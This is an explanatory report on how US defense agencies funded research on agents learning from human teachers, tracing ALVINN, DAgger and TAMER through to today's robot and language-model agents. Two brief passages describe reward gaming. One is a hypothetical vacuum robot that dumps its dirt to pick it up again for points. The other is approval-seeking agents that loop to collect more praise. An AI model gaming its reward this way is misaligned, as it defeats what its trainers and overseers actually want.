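# How defense funding has shaped research on agents learning from human teammates

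## How defense agencies fund research, and how machines learn from people

Interactive learning is machine learning in which a person teaches a system while it acts. The person may show it what to do, take over when it errs, tell it that it has done well or badly, or choose between two things it has done. In the best-known civilian use, companies that build chatbots have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model to give the kind people preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Research on interactive learning is much older than chatbots, and US defense agencies have paid for a good deal of it since the 1980s. They have also paid for studies of how people and machines work in teams and when people should trust a machine.

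A military would want machines that learn from people because a soldier who works beside a robot has to be able to correct it without being a programmer. It is hard to tell how much the agencies' funding determined which ideas researchers pursued, or how much of the resulting work carried over into AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what the people responsible for them intend.

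### The agencies and how they choose projects

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958, funds research through programs with an end date. A program manager thinks up the program, writes the funding call (the public document describing the research an agency wants to fund), chooses the teams and sets their tests. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, they typically serve for less than five years. DARPA's *Our Research*, a page from 2016, reports about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs, which lasted three to five years on average. A former program manager writing in *The DARPA Model* contrasts the agency with the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science at US universities. DARPA's managers run their programs actively, and the teams have to meet milestones for a program to continue. When a program ends, the agency moves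 its money elsewhere, so a research group that wants to continue the work needs another funder.

The Office of Naval Research instead keeps a single broad call open for about a year, then replaces it, and does not put the funded projects through a common test at the end. Its *FY25 Long Range Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Navy and Marine Corps* invites proposals across science and engineering from universities and companies anywhere in the world, so long as the work could improve Navy and Marine Corps operations.

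The Air Force Office of Scientific Research also keeps a standing call, and it expects to fund only fundamental research. Under the June 2026 call, a typical award is $100,000 to $300,000 a year, mostly for three years, out of about $200 million in all. Each topic has a named program officer, and several of these officers urge applicants to contact them before writing a full proposal. Proposals must now pass a screen that considers, among other things, whether they produce "immediately demonstrable results" and whether they advance the President's policy priorities. The demand for immediate results is an odd one for basic research. Reviewers then give equal weight to technical merit and to the work's potential relationship to defense missions. Sharp's *AFOSR officials outline basic research funding process* describes a simpler process for older grants, in which a panel, normally of two internal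 experts and one external, scored each proposal, and the program manager considered the scores before making a recommendation.

The Army Research Laboratory employs its own scientists and also funds work at universities and companies through the Army Research Office, which dates from 1951. *Army Research Office (ARO)* (Ford, 2023), a set of slides by one of the office's program managers, gives the average grant to a single laboratory as about $141,000 a year for 3.4 years, or a little under half a million dollars. Large awards to teams from several disciplines run to about $1.5 million a year for up to five years. The U.S. Army's *Dr. Jessie Chen says human factors research can improve how Soldiers interact* profiles a psychologist who joined the laboratory in 2003 and studies how soldiers supervise intelligent machines. Scientists like Chen also work with university groups, so a paper's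 authors can include the funder's own employees.

### Basic and applied research

The Pentagon sorts its research and development budget by the character of the work, with codes that run from 6.1 to 6.8. Code 6.1 is basic research, which looks for general knowledge with no particular product in view. Ford tells applicants that proposals about specific devices fall outside the Army Research Office's mission. Code 6.2 is applied research, which turns such knowledge toward a recognized military need. The higher codes cover prototypes, weapons in development and systems already in service. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official budget listing under the department's new name, has these amounts in billions of dollars:

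| Fiscal year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Applied research (6.2) | 6.23 | 7.94 | 6.09 |
| DARPA, all codes | 4.41 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| All research, development and testing | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |

Basic and applied research together made up about 5% of the 2026 total. The 2027 figures are only the administration's request. Congress was still negotiating in November, and the stopgap funding expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

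These categories are too broad to show how much money goes to a subject as narrow as interactive learning. The Army, for instance, had a separate $17 million line for basic research in artificial intelligence in 2026. It requested nothing for that line in 2027, but it can pay for similar work under more general headings.

Universities depend on the basic research budget, though it is small compared with the rest. In 2022 they received $1.56 billion, nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Pentagon supplied 46% of all federal money for university research in computer and information sciences.

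### Agent, policy and reward function

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. For a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, the situation (researchers say "state") includes where it is, how much charge it has left and whether the floor beneath it is dirty. Its actions are to move, turn, vacuum or return to the dock.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and it can involve chance. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), defines it as a probability for every action in every state. For example, when the battery is low, the agent might have a 95% chance of heading for the dock and a 5% chance of carrying on.

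The reward function is a rule that scores behavior. The vacuum's might give one point for each gram of dirt and take away ten for hitting someone's foot. In reinforcement learning the agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy so as to raise the total score it can expect,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a gram of dirt ten steps away is worth about a third of a gram now.

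Writing a good reward function is harder than it looks. A robot vacuum that earns points for dirt picked up could score very well by emptying its bin onto the carpet and picking the dirt up again. This is a major reason to have people teach agents directly, because people can often recognize what they want even when they can't write it as a formula.

### Four ways to teach an agent

A machine can learn from a demonstration by recording a person performing the task. For example, as the owner steers the vacuum around the flat by remote control, the machine stores each situation with the action the owner took. It can then copy those choices directly, which is called behavioral cloning, or infer a reward function that would explain them and train itself on that, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The Army laboratory has used inverse reinforcement learning to study people. The National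 Academies' *2022 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024) describes a project with the University of Arizona that followed 60 participants a day for more than six months in a simulated game and inferred from their play how they avoid collisions when an AI agent shares the space.

Teaching by demonstration requires a person who is good at the task. Zhang and colleagues note that some tasks are too hard for people to do well, and that good recordings are expensive. The National Academies' reviewers worried that much of this work assumes an expert at peak performance, when the person may be performing poorly or even deliberately feeding the machine bad data. They also saw a risk that, as more tasks become automatic, people will lose the skill they would need to teach them.

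With intervention, the machine acts and a person steps in to correct it. For example, someone walks behind the vacuum and takes the controls when it nears the stairs, and the correction becomes training data. In one version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the person only blocks disastrous actions, and the blocked cases are used to train a second program to do the blocking. The person spends less time performing the task but has to watch constantly, which is demanding. Chen told the U.S. Army that in well-known incidents with Tesla's and Uber's automated driving, the human supervisors "stopped paying attention after a while", and that when they needed to act it was too late.

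Evaluative feedback is a signal such as "good" or "bad" about what the machine has just done. The person needs only to judge, and need not be able to do the task at all, so the agent can end up better at it than its teacher. The difficulty moves to the machine's side, because it isn't obvious what "good" means. One method takes it as a vote that the action was right, and allows for mistakes. If the person gives the correct signal with probability C, and "right" has outnumbered "wrong" by Δ for some action, the method gives that action a weight of

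C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If a teacher is right 80% of the time, an action with two more votes for it than against it has about a 94% chance of being right. Another method treats the feedback as the reward itself. A third treats it as a comparison with how the agent usually behaves, which fits people's tendency to stop praising what they have come to expect. An owner who cheered the first time a robot vacuum went round a chair will not cheer the fiftieth time, and a machine that treats praise as reward might learn that going round chairs no longer matters. Zhang and colleagues review experiments with simulated feedback, which found that the success of such methods depends heavily on whether the feedback is of the kind they assume.

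In a preference query, a person sees two behaviors and picks the better one. In the work that Zhang and colleagues survey, the behaviors were shown in clips of one or two seconds. This method suits tasks that a person can neither perform nor grade movement by movement, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body, though the person must still be able to tell which behavior is better. It also takes little of the person's time. In one study, people gave feedback on as little as 1% of what the agent did. But each answer carries little information, so the machine has to work out from many answers what made the chosen clips better.

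### Teams and trust

Human-autonomy teaming research treats a machine as a team member with its own role, so that the people and the machine depend on each other's work. The Army Research Laboratory has made this research one of its top priorities. It is as much about people as about software. One project that the National Academies reviewed asked how the make-up of a mixed team affects its performance, and whether people accept an AI teammate more readily if it seems competent or if it seems warm. The word "team" may overstate what the machines deliver, though. Chen says that automation makes the person "a supervisor rather than an operator", which sounds more like command than a relationship between colleagues. She stresses that this relationship needs transparency, meaning that the supervisor should be able to see easily what the machine intends, why, and what it plans to do next.

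Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do. Suppose a navigation aid picks the right route 95% of the time on roads and 50% of the time across open country. A driver with calibrated trust follows it on roads and checks it elsewhere. Drivers who always follow it or always ignore it trust it too much or too little, and will do worse than they could have. More trust is therefore not always better, which matters when a funder's stated aim is machines that soldiers can trust. Trust is also hard to measure, since what people say about a machine can differ from how they use it.

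### Tracing a funder's influence

The strongest evidence that research was funded is the paper's acknowledgment line, where the authors name their funders. It is also the easiest evidence to read too much into. A laboratory with five grants may list them all on a paper that grew out of one. The line also doesn't show who had the idea, or whether the authors had it before they received the grant.

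Funding calls show when an agency asked for a method. If the first papers on it came afterward from teams that the agency paid, the agency plausibly influenced the work. But the idea may have come from a professor first, since officials do not write calls in isolation. Windham, in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, calls the agency mostly "bottom-up", meaning that program managers propose programs in consultation with researchers. Ford also recommends that applicants to the Army Research Office write to the program manager first. A match with a narrow call, such as one for a single DARPA program, is stronger evidence of influence than a match with the Navy's standing announcement, which almost any good engineering project fits. A large collection of calls can show how an agency's interests shifted, but not where those interests came from.

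Program tests are probably the best evidence that a funder steered the work. A team that must reach a milestone for its program to continue will spend its time on whatever the milestone measures. The tests don't show whether anyone kept working in that direction after the program ended.

Individual careers can show the influence of defense funding. Chen began work on human-robot interaction after Michael Barnes, who headed one of the laboratory's field offices, approached her to do research for a new Army program. Her employer chose the subject, and her career followed from it. The influence is less clear when a student trains on a defense grant and later joins an AI company, because the student might have learned the same skills on a civilian grant.

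Citations record which earlier work an author chose to credit, so they leave out influences that the author didn't acknowledge. A chain of citations from an AI alignment paper back to a Navy-funded one is good evidence that the later authors knew the earlier work, but weaker evidence that they needed it.

None of this shows whether the work would have happened without defense funding. Program managers try to pick people who are likely to succeed, and such people are also likely to find money elsewhere. Ford writes that the Army's program managers want to fund science that "may be otherwise unexplored", but that is the agency's own description of its aim. The Pentagon supplies nearly half of the federal money for university computer science, so it is also hard to find a comparable group of researchers unaffected by its choices. In principle, one could compare the later work of applicants who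 scored just above and just below the cutoff that Sharp describes, but this would require the scores of rejected proposals, which agencies do not normally publish. A rougher check is to look for groups that reached the same idea at about the same time without defense money. Where such a group exists, the funding more likely changed the date or scale of the work than the idea itself.

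## Learning to drive from a human driver: ALVINN and DAgger

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a program that steered a van from camera images. Dean Pomerleau built it at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, and its best-known version learned to steer in about five minutes while a person drove. This was behavioral cloning on real roads, and it exposed the method's main weakness, that small mistakes lead to bigger ones. About twenty years later, researchers at the same university published DAgger, a general remedy that engineers now use to train robots and language-model agents. Defense agencies helped pay for both projects.

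### What DARPA wanted from the vehicle

In October 1983 DARPA proposed to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), uses three military applications to drive the research: an autonomous land vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help the commander of a carrier group manage a battle. DARPA thought the land vehicles could scout deep in enemy territory, bring up supplies, handle ammunition and deliver weapons.

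DARPA wanted a vehicle with an expert system (a program that applies rules based on experts' knowledge) containing about 6,500 navigation rules, and a vision system that would turn camera images into a symbolic description of the surroundings. It did not ask for a vehicle that learned to steer from a driver. DARPA's plan includes machine learning in its general list of capabilities to improve, but not in its description of the vehicle.

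DARPA also set a demonstration for each year, listed in *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985). In 1985 the vehicle had to follow 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h, with no obstacles to avoid. By 1990 it was to cross 20 km of woodland and drive 50 km on roads at up to 50 km/h. Martin Marietta, a defense contractor, built the official vehicle, and Carnegie Mellon was one of a dozen organizations working on its vision. The university also had its own test vehicle, a modified Chevy van called the Navlab. DARPA paid for work on that too, according to the sponsor line in *NAVLAB* (1987), by Dowling, Guzikowski and colleagues.

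The title page of *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), which reports on the first version, credits three contracts from the Office of Naval Research, a grant from the National Science Foundation, and two contracts from DARPA, one of them under Strategic Computing and titled "Road Following". That narrow title suggests DARPA chose the problem. It probably didn't choose the method, since its plan had asked for something quite different. *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (National Research Council, 2002) attributes ALVINN to a wish to reduce hand tuning. Engineers had to adjust the official vehicle's first road-following program by hand for different roads and conditions. ALVINN came too late to be used on that vehicle.

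### A network that learned from drawings

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. To train the network, a programmer gives it an image and the right answer, and a procedure called back-propagation changes every weight slightly to bring the output closer to that answer.

The first version of ALVINN learned from computer-drawn roads, though accounts usually describe it as learning from a driver. Pomerleau thought it would be too laborious to collect real images of enough roads in enough conditions, so he wrote a program that drew artificial ones, with nearly 200 settings for features such as width, curvature and shadows. He trained the network on 1,200 of these drawings. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and had 45 output units for steering directions.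 On new drawings, it came within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time.

On the van, the network drove a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny fall weather, at half a meter per second, which is slower than walking pace. Another group at Carnegie Mellon had driven the same course twice as fast with a conventional program on a faster computer. But Pomerleau points out that the conventional approach had taken many months to develop and tune, while his network trained in half an hour once he had the road-drawing program.

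In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues call ALVINN one of the earliest and best-known successes of learning by imitation. They cite the first ALVINN paper but describe the later network.

### Five minutes with a driver

Pomerleau presented the version that learned from a driver in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a 1990 conference paper, and explained the training at length in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network he describes in the second paper is much smaller than the original network. It has 960 input units for the camera image, 5 units in the middle and 30 for the steering direction, with just under 5,000 connections between them.

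The network had to produce a hill of activity centered on the direction in which the driver was steering. A unit at distance d from that direction should have the value

e^(−d²/10),

so a unit exactly on it gets 1, its neighbors about 0.90, and units five places away about 0.08. Two nearly identical views of a road then need only slightly different outputs, which makes the task easier to learn. When the network drove, the van steered toward the hill's center of mass.

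Learning from a human driver in this way has two problems. A long straight stretch of road produces hundreds of nearly identical images, and training on them makes the network forget how to take curves. More seriously, a good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to get back there from the edge. The network copies the driver imperfectly, so it will sometimes drift. It then sees the road from an angle that was in none of its training images, steers worse, and drifts further. Pomerleau predicted this in his 1989 report, before he tried training on a human driver.

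His remedy was to use software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 cm. The software moved near parts of the scene more than distant parts to keep the perspective right. The resulting images showed the road as it would have looked with the van up to 1.75 meters out of place. For each image, the software also adjusted the driver's steering direction to allow for the displacement.

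The 15 images then replaced 15 of the 200 that the program kept for training. The program removed the ten images on which the network already did best, which kept straight roads from crowding out the curves. It picked the other five at random so that images of the driver's steering mistakes wouldn't accumulate.

The network needed about 50 rounds of this, or roughly five minutes with a person driving at 4 miles per hour. It could then drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not seen before. No other system using sensors had driven the Navlab half as fast. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and each could drive the van for up to half a mile, until the road ended or it came to a difficult intersection. Without being programmed to, the middle units learned to respond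 to painted lines where the road had them, and to the road's edges and shape on single-lane roads. The National Research Council reports speeds of over 80 km/h by 1991, presumably in the faster vehicle Carnegie Mellon was then building.

The driver supplied the steering direction for only one in every 15 training images, and software calculated the rest. This worked because Pomerleau knew what kind of mistake the van would make and could use geometry to work out the right response. The same approach would be much harder for a robot that folds laundry, because nobody can list all the ways a shirt might get tangled or work out the correct movement for each.

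### How small mistakes build up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the problem a mathematical form. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that J is the total cost one can expect. A machine has learned by copying an expert, and in the situations that the expert gets into, it picks a different action with probability ε. Then

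J(machine) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square arises because the machine has T chances to make its first mistake, and nearly T steps can remain after it. That mistake may take the machine somewhere the expert never went, where its low error rate no longer applies, so it may do badly on every remaining step.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the machine matched the expert 99% of the time. The bound is pessimistic, since a machine that never recovered from its first mistake would take about 37 wrong steps out of 100 on average. Still, that is far more than the one wrong step that a 1% error rate would suggest, and Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

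### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects an expert's advice on the situations that the machine itself gets into. In one test, which used a racing game, a person first drives a lap, and the program trains a policy on the recording, as in behavioral cloning. Then the policy drives a lap, and the person supplies the correct steering for each image that came up. The program adds these labeled images to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it. The new policy drives the next lap, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the program keeps the policy that did best in a validation test. If an early policy keeps drifting to the edge of the track, the data will soon contain many views from the edge, each labeled with the person's steering for getting away from it.

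The expert can also keep control part of the time in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

For DAgger, the bound becomes

J(machine) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the middle term is 1 instead of 100. A good driver can usually correct a small drift within a few steps, so u is small for lane keeping. But if one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the middle term is 100 again, so DAgger helps little with mistakes from which the expert couldn't recover.

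The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means different things in the two formulas. For behavioral cloning, it is the error rate in the situations the expert encountered. For DAgger, it is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations that came up in training, including those caused by the early policies' mistakes, and this is harder to keep low. If it were 5% instead of 1%, the middle term would be 5, which is still much better than 100. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, and its proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, which large neural networks need not have.

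### Tests in games, and who paid

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering with a joystick. The kart could fall off the track, which floats in space. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps because the laps were all much alike. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

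The second test was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. That program always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so a policy that only copied it got stuck whenever it ended up right against one. A policy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck and traveled about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 or so. In a third test, on handwriting, DAgger raised the share of correctly read characters from 83.6% to 85.5%, but an older method called SEARN did about as well. Only the first test, also a video game, used a human teacher.

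Ross and colleagues acknowledge support from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council and from an Office of Naval Research grant for a project called "Reasoning in Reduced Information Spaces". The Navy grant's title doesn't mention imitation or human teachers, and the idea had forerunners in SEARN and in Ross and Bagnell's earlier methods. This gives little reason to think the Navy asked for DAgger, though it paid for some of the time the three spent developing it.

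DAgger is awkward to use on a real vehicle because the machine has to be allowed to make mistakes while a person shows how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. Having the person take over when something goes wrong is often more practical, and the Army later funded research on learning from such interventions.

### Robots and language-model agents today

Robot researchers now often start with a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, then use DAgger to improve it on particular tasks. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reports tests on three real tasks: inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball. The success rate rose over successive rounds, while human steering fell or stayed about the same. *FlowDAgger* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and uses a handful of human interventions to train a small additional policy that guides it.

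Other projects change what the person does. In *SteerUMI* (2026), people record their corrections with handheld devices, so nobody has to run the robot. *BEE* (2026) keeps the robot close to people's corrections only in the directions of movement where those corrections are consistent, and uses reinforcement learning in the directions where they vary. In *DreamVLA* (2026), the expert is a program that demonstrates, in simulation, complete recoveries from a humanoid robot's failures.

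Language-model agents have the same problem as the van. An agent that fixes software may take dozens of turns to search files, edit code and run tests, and one early mistake can put it in a situation that its training examples never covered. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents trained by imitation departed from their expert. The gap grew sharply between about the 10th and the 30th turn, and kept growing. As a remedy, they let the student model begin a task and had a stronger model take over at a random turn. In one case, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the stronger model then found and fixed it. Training on 961 such examples and 2,000 ordinary ones produced an agent that solved 40% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, compared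 with 36% for an agent trained on 3,000 ordinary examples.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher always labels the turn with the action it would have taken. The smaller student solved 27.3% of the problems, against 22.9% with ordinary imitation, and the larger one solved 29.8%, against 23.4%. These are small models, and some larger ones did better with other training, but the comparison between methods is fair because the students and the software around them were the same.

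Both studies keep DAgger's method but use another model as the teacher, which removes the human oversight that made DAgger a form of interactive learning. Automatic checks only partly make up for this. Lauffer and colleagues kept only attempts whose code passed all its tests, and still found that some of these taught bad habits, such as repeatedly reading the same files. When they left those attempts in, the score fell from 40% to 36.4%.

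Both teams name DAgger as their starting point, so their work clearly builds on Navy-funded research. The new work's funding is harder to trace. Lauffer and colleagues did theirs at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, so private money presumably paid for it. Li and colleagues work at Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich, but that doesn't show who sponsored their research. It is also unclear whether defense agencies paid for any of the robot projects.

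## Training by approval and disapproval: TAMER, from DARPA to the Army

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a person trains an agent by telling it whether it has done well or badly. This requires less of the trainer than DAgger does, since the trainer only has to judge the agent's actions. W. Bradley Knox, then a graduate student at the University of Texas at Austin, published the method in 2008 with Peter Stone, a professor there. DARPA and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the work. In 2017, the Army Research Laboratory rebuilt the method around a deep neural network.

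### What DARPA asked for

The DARPA money came from the Bootstrapped Learning program. A few months before the funding call, its program manager, Dan Oblinger (2006), set out the plan in slides titled *Bootstrapped Learning*. He argued that any military hardware with a processor, sensors and moving parts should be "field trainable", because nobody can program for every contingency, and missions and enemy tactics change faster than software updates arrive. In his main example, an intelligence officer suspects that people are smuggling bomb materials by passing them from one truck to another. The officer teaches the unit's drones what such a transfer looks like and how to photograph the inside of the truck, and tells them to spend no more than 5% of their time on the task.

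In 2007 this was far from normal practice. In Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007), Roger Mailler of SRI International, the research institute that led the program's first phase, said that drones had to return to base for reprogramming and then months of testing each time a mission's requirements changed. DARPA's contract with SRI describes computers that people have "taught rather than programmed". It lists several ways to teach them, including telling, demonstrating, giving examples, and giving feedback as a score.

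DARPA planned the tests so that teams couldn't write a special program for each task. Some teams built the learning software, and a separate team wrote the lessons, which it arranged in "ladders" from simple ideas to complex ones. The ladder for the truck example has eight rungs, and the machine has to learn what the rear of a truck is before it can learn what a transfer is. From the second phase on, the software would face ladders that its builders had never seen. Human students would take the same lessons, and the machine's mark would be its improvement as a share of theirs:

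(machine's score after − machine's score before) / (humans' score after − humans' score before).

If the lessons raised the students' score from 20 points to 80 and the machine's from 20 to 50, the machine would get 50%, because it gained half as many points as the students. If the machine failed a rung, it could look up the answer and continue. A second score was the percentage of rungs it passed on its own.

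TAMER fits only one part of this plan. Oblinger wanted machines that could learn from spoken instruction, gestures and diagrams, while TAMER takes in a single number. But his list of teaching methods included feedback on performance, so TAMER matches this program's goals much more closely than DAgger matched those of its Navy grant.

### How TAMER learns

A TAMER agent has a model that predicts what signal the trainer would give for any action. At each step, the agent takes the available action with the highest predicted signal. If the trainer then responds, the program adjusts the model so that its prediction is closer to the actual response. The agent never receives the game's own score.

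In the first test, which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, ran on the video game Tetris, the model described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). It predicted the trainer's signal from the changes a move would cause:

predicted signal = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …,

where Δ₁ is the change in the first number and w₁ is a weight that says how much the trainer seems to like or dislike that change. After each signal h, every weight changes by

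α × (h − predicted signal) × Δ,

where α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning.

For example, suppose the weight for holes is −0.1, the weight for the tallest column is −0.2, and α is 0.1. The agent places a piece that makes two holes and raises the tallest column by one. The model predicts −0.1 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.4. The trainer presses the key for disapproval, which counts as −1, so the error is −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6. The weight for holes changes by 0.1 × (−0.6) × 2 = −0.12 and becomes −0.22. The weight for the tallest column changes by 0.1 × (−0.6) × 1 = −0.06 and becomes −0.26.

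That one key press can change the agent's next choice. Suppose one move makes three holes without raising the tallest column, and another makes no holes but raises it by two. With the old weights, the predictions were −0.3 for the first move and −0.4 for the second, so the agent would have chosen the first. With the new weights, they are −0.66 and −0.52, so it chooses the second.

The agent considers only the next signal, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would try to collect as much approval as possible over the whole game. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who sees a piece cover a gap will disapprove at once, even if the mistake only loses the game twenty moves later. The agent therefore avoids one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning, working out which of many earlier actions caused a late reward, but it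 can't look further ahead than its trainer.

If the trainer gives no signal, the model doesn't change, since the trainer may have stopped watching or may simply be satisfied.

In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, so the trainer could respond to each move, but many tasks are too fast for that. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, deal with this by spreading each signal over the recent past, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each moment. In their second test, a simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that people respond 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after what they see, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action that was on the screen from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the signal then gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

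### Sixty-six lines of Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well, four had no background in computer science, and none knew how the agent learned. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, though each trainer had already done two practice runs with other agents.

| Method | Average lines cleared at its best | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
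| TAMER | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The figures for the other methods come from earlier publications by other researchers. TAMER learned by far the fastest, but the best automatic method eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the agent could get any better. Knox and Stone suspect that the program updated its weights poorly or that its model was too simple to represent what the trainers wanted. Either is possible, since some of the much better players used the same kind of description of the board. TAMER was a poor choice for a computer game, where failed attempts do no damage, but it makes more sense for a robot that could break something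 during a long period of trial and error.

The second test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents, which did better than a carefully tuned automatic learner for the first five attempts and about as well after that. Agents with the five best trainers beat the automatic learner throughout, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than it. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. This is encouraging for DARPA's hope that people who can't program could teach machines, though four people is a very small sample.

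### What people mean by "good"

TAMER treats each signal as a fixed judgment of an action. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, and chose a model that could keep adjusting. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that the problem is more fundamental, because a person's response to an action depends on what the learner usually does.

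They tested this with online workers, who each trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. The workers could respond to every step on a scale from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Some saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green for the first two rounds. Others saw an alright dog that avoided the green but took a detour, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the workers were judging the same behavior.

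To describe what the workers were doing, MacGlashan and colleagues use the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q is how well things will go if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V is how well they will go if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose crossing the green is worth 1 point, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The middle column below gives the advantage of the detour for each dog, using these invented values. The last column gives the workers' average response to the first step of the third round.

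| Dog's earlier behavior | Advantage of the detour | Average response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 1 = 5 | 9.8 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

Workers rewarded the detour when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise, so the experiment clearly counts against the idea that people judge an action the same way regardless of what the learner did before. The advantage function doesn't fit the results perfectly either, because it predicts neutral feedback for the "alright" dog, whose behavior hadn't changed, and workers punished that dog too. Perhaps they expected progress.

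MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats the trainer's signal as an advantage. Approval makes an action more likely and disapproval makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the signal. TAMER treats the signal as a target for the model's prediction, so weak praise can count against an action. If the model predicts 5 for an action and the trainer gives 1, the error is −4, and the model lowers its prediction for that action.

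This happened on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, the trainer gave many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When the robot saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviors, each in under two minutes, including going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. With TAMER, it kept forgetting what it had learned and failed at the two behaviors that the trainer had built up in stages. But the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and knew what kind of praise it needed, so these trials show less about how an ordinary user would do.

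MacGlashan and colleagues also warn against training agents to maximize total approval. Earlier studies found that such agents often get into loops. A dog praised for each step toward the door could earn more praise by stepping back and approaching again. TAMER avoids this because it chooses actions based only on the next signal it expects.

### Deep TAMER at the Army Research Laboratory

TAMER reached the Army when Garrett Warnell, Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern of the Army Research Laboratory developed Deep TAMER with Stone, one of TAMER's inventors. The original model needed someone to choose useful numbers to describe the situation, such as the number of holes in a Tetris board, but a robot with a camera gets only an image. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent that could learn from images in minutes, and tested it on the Atari game Bowling.

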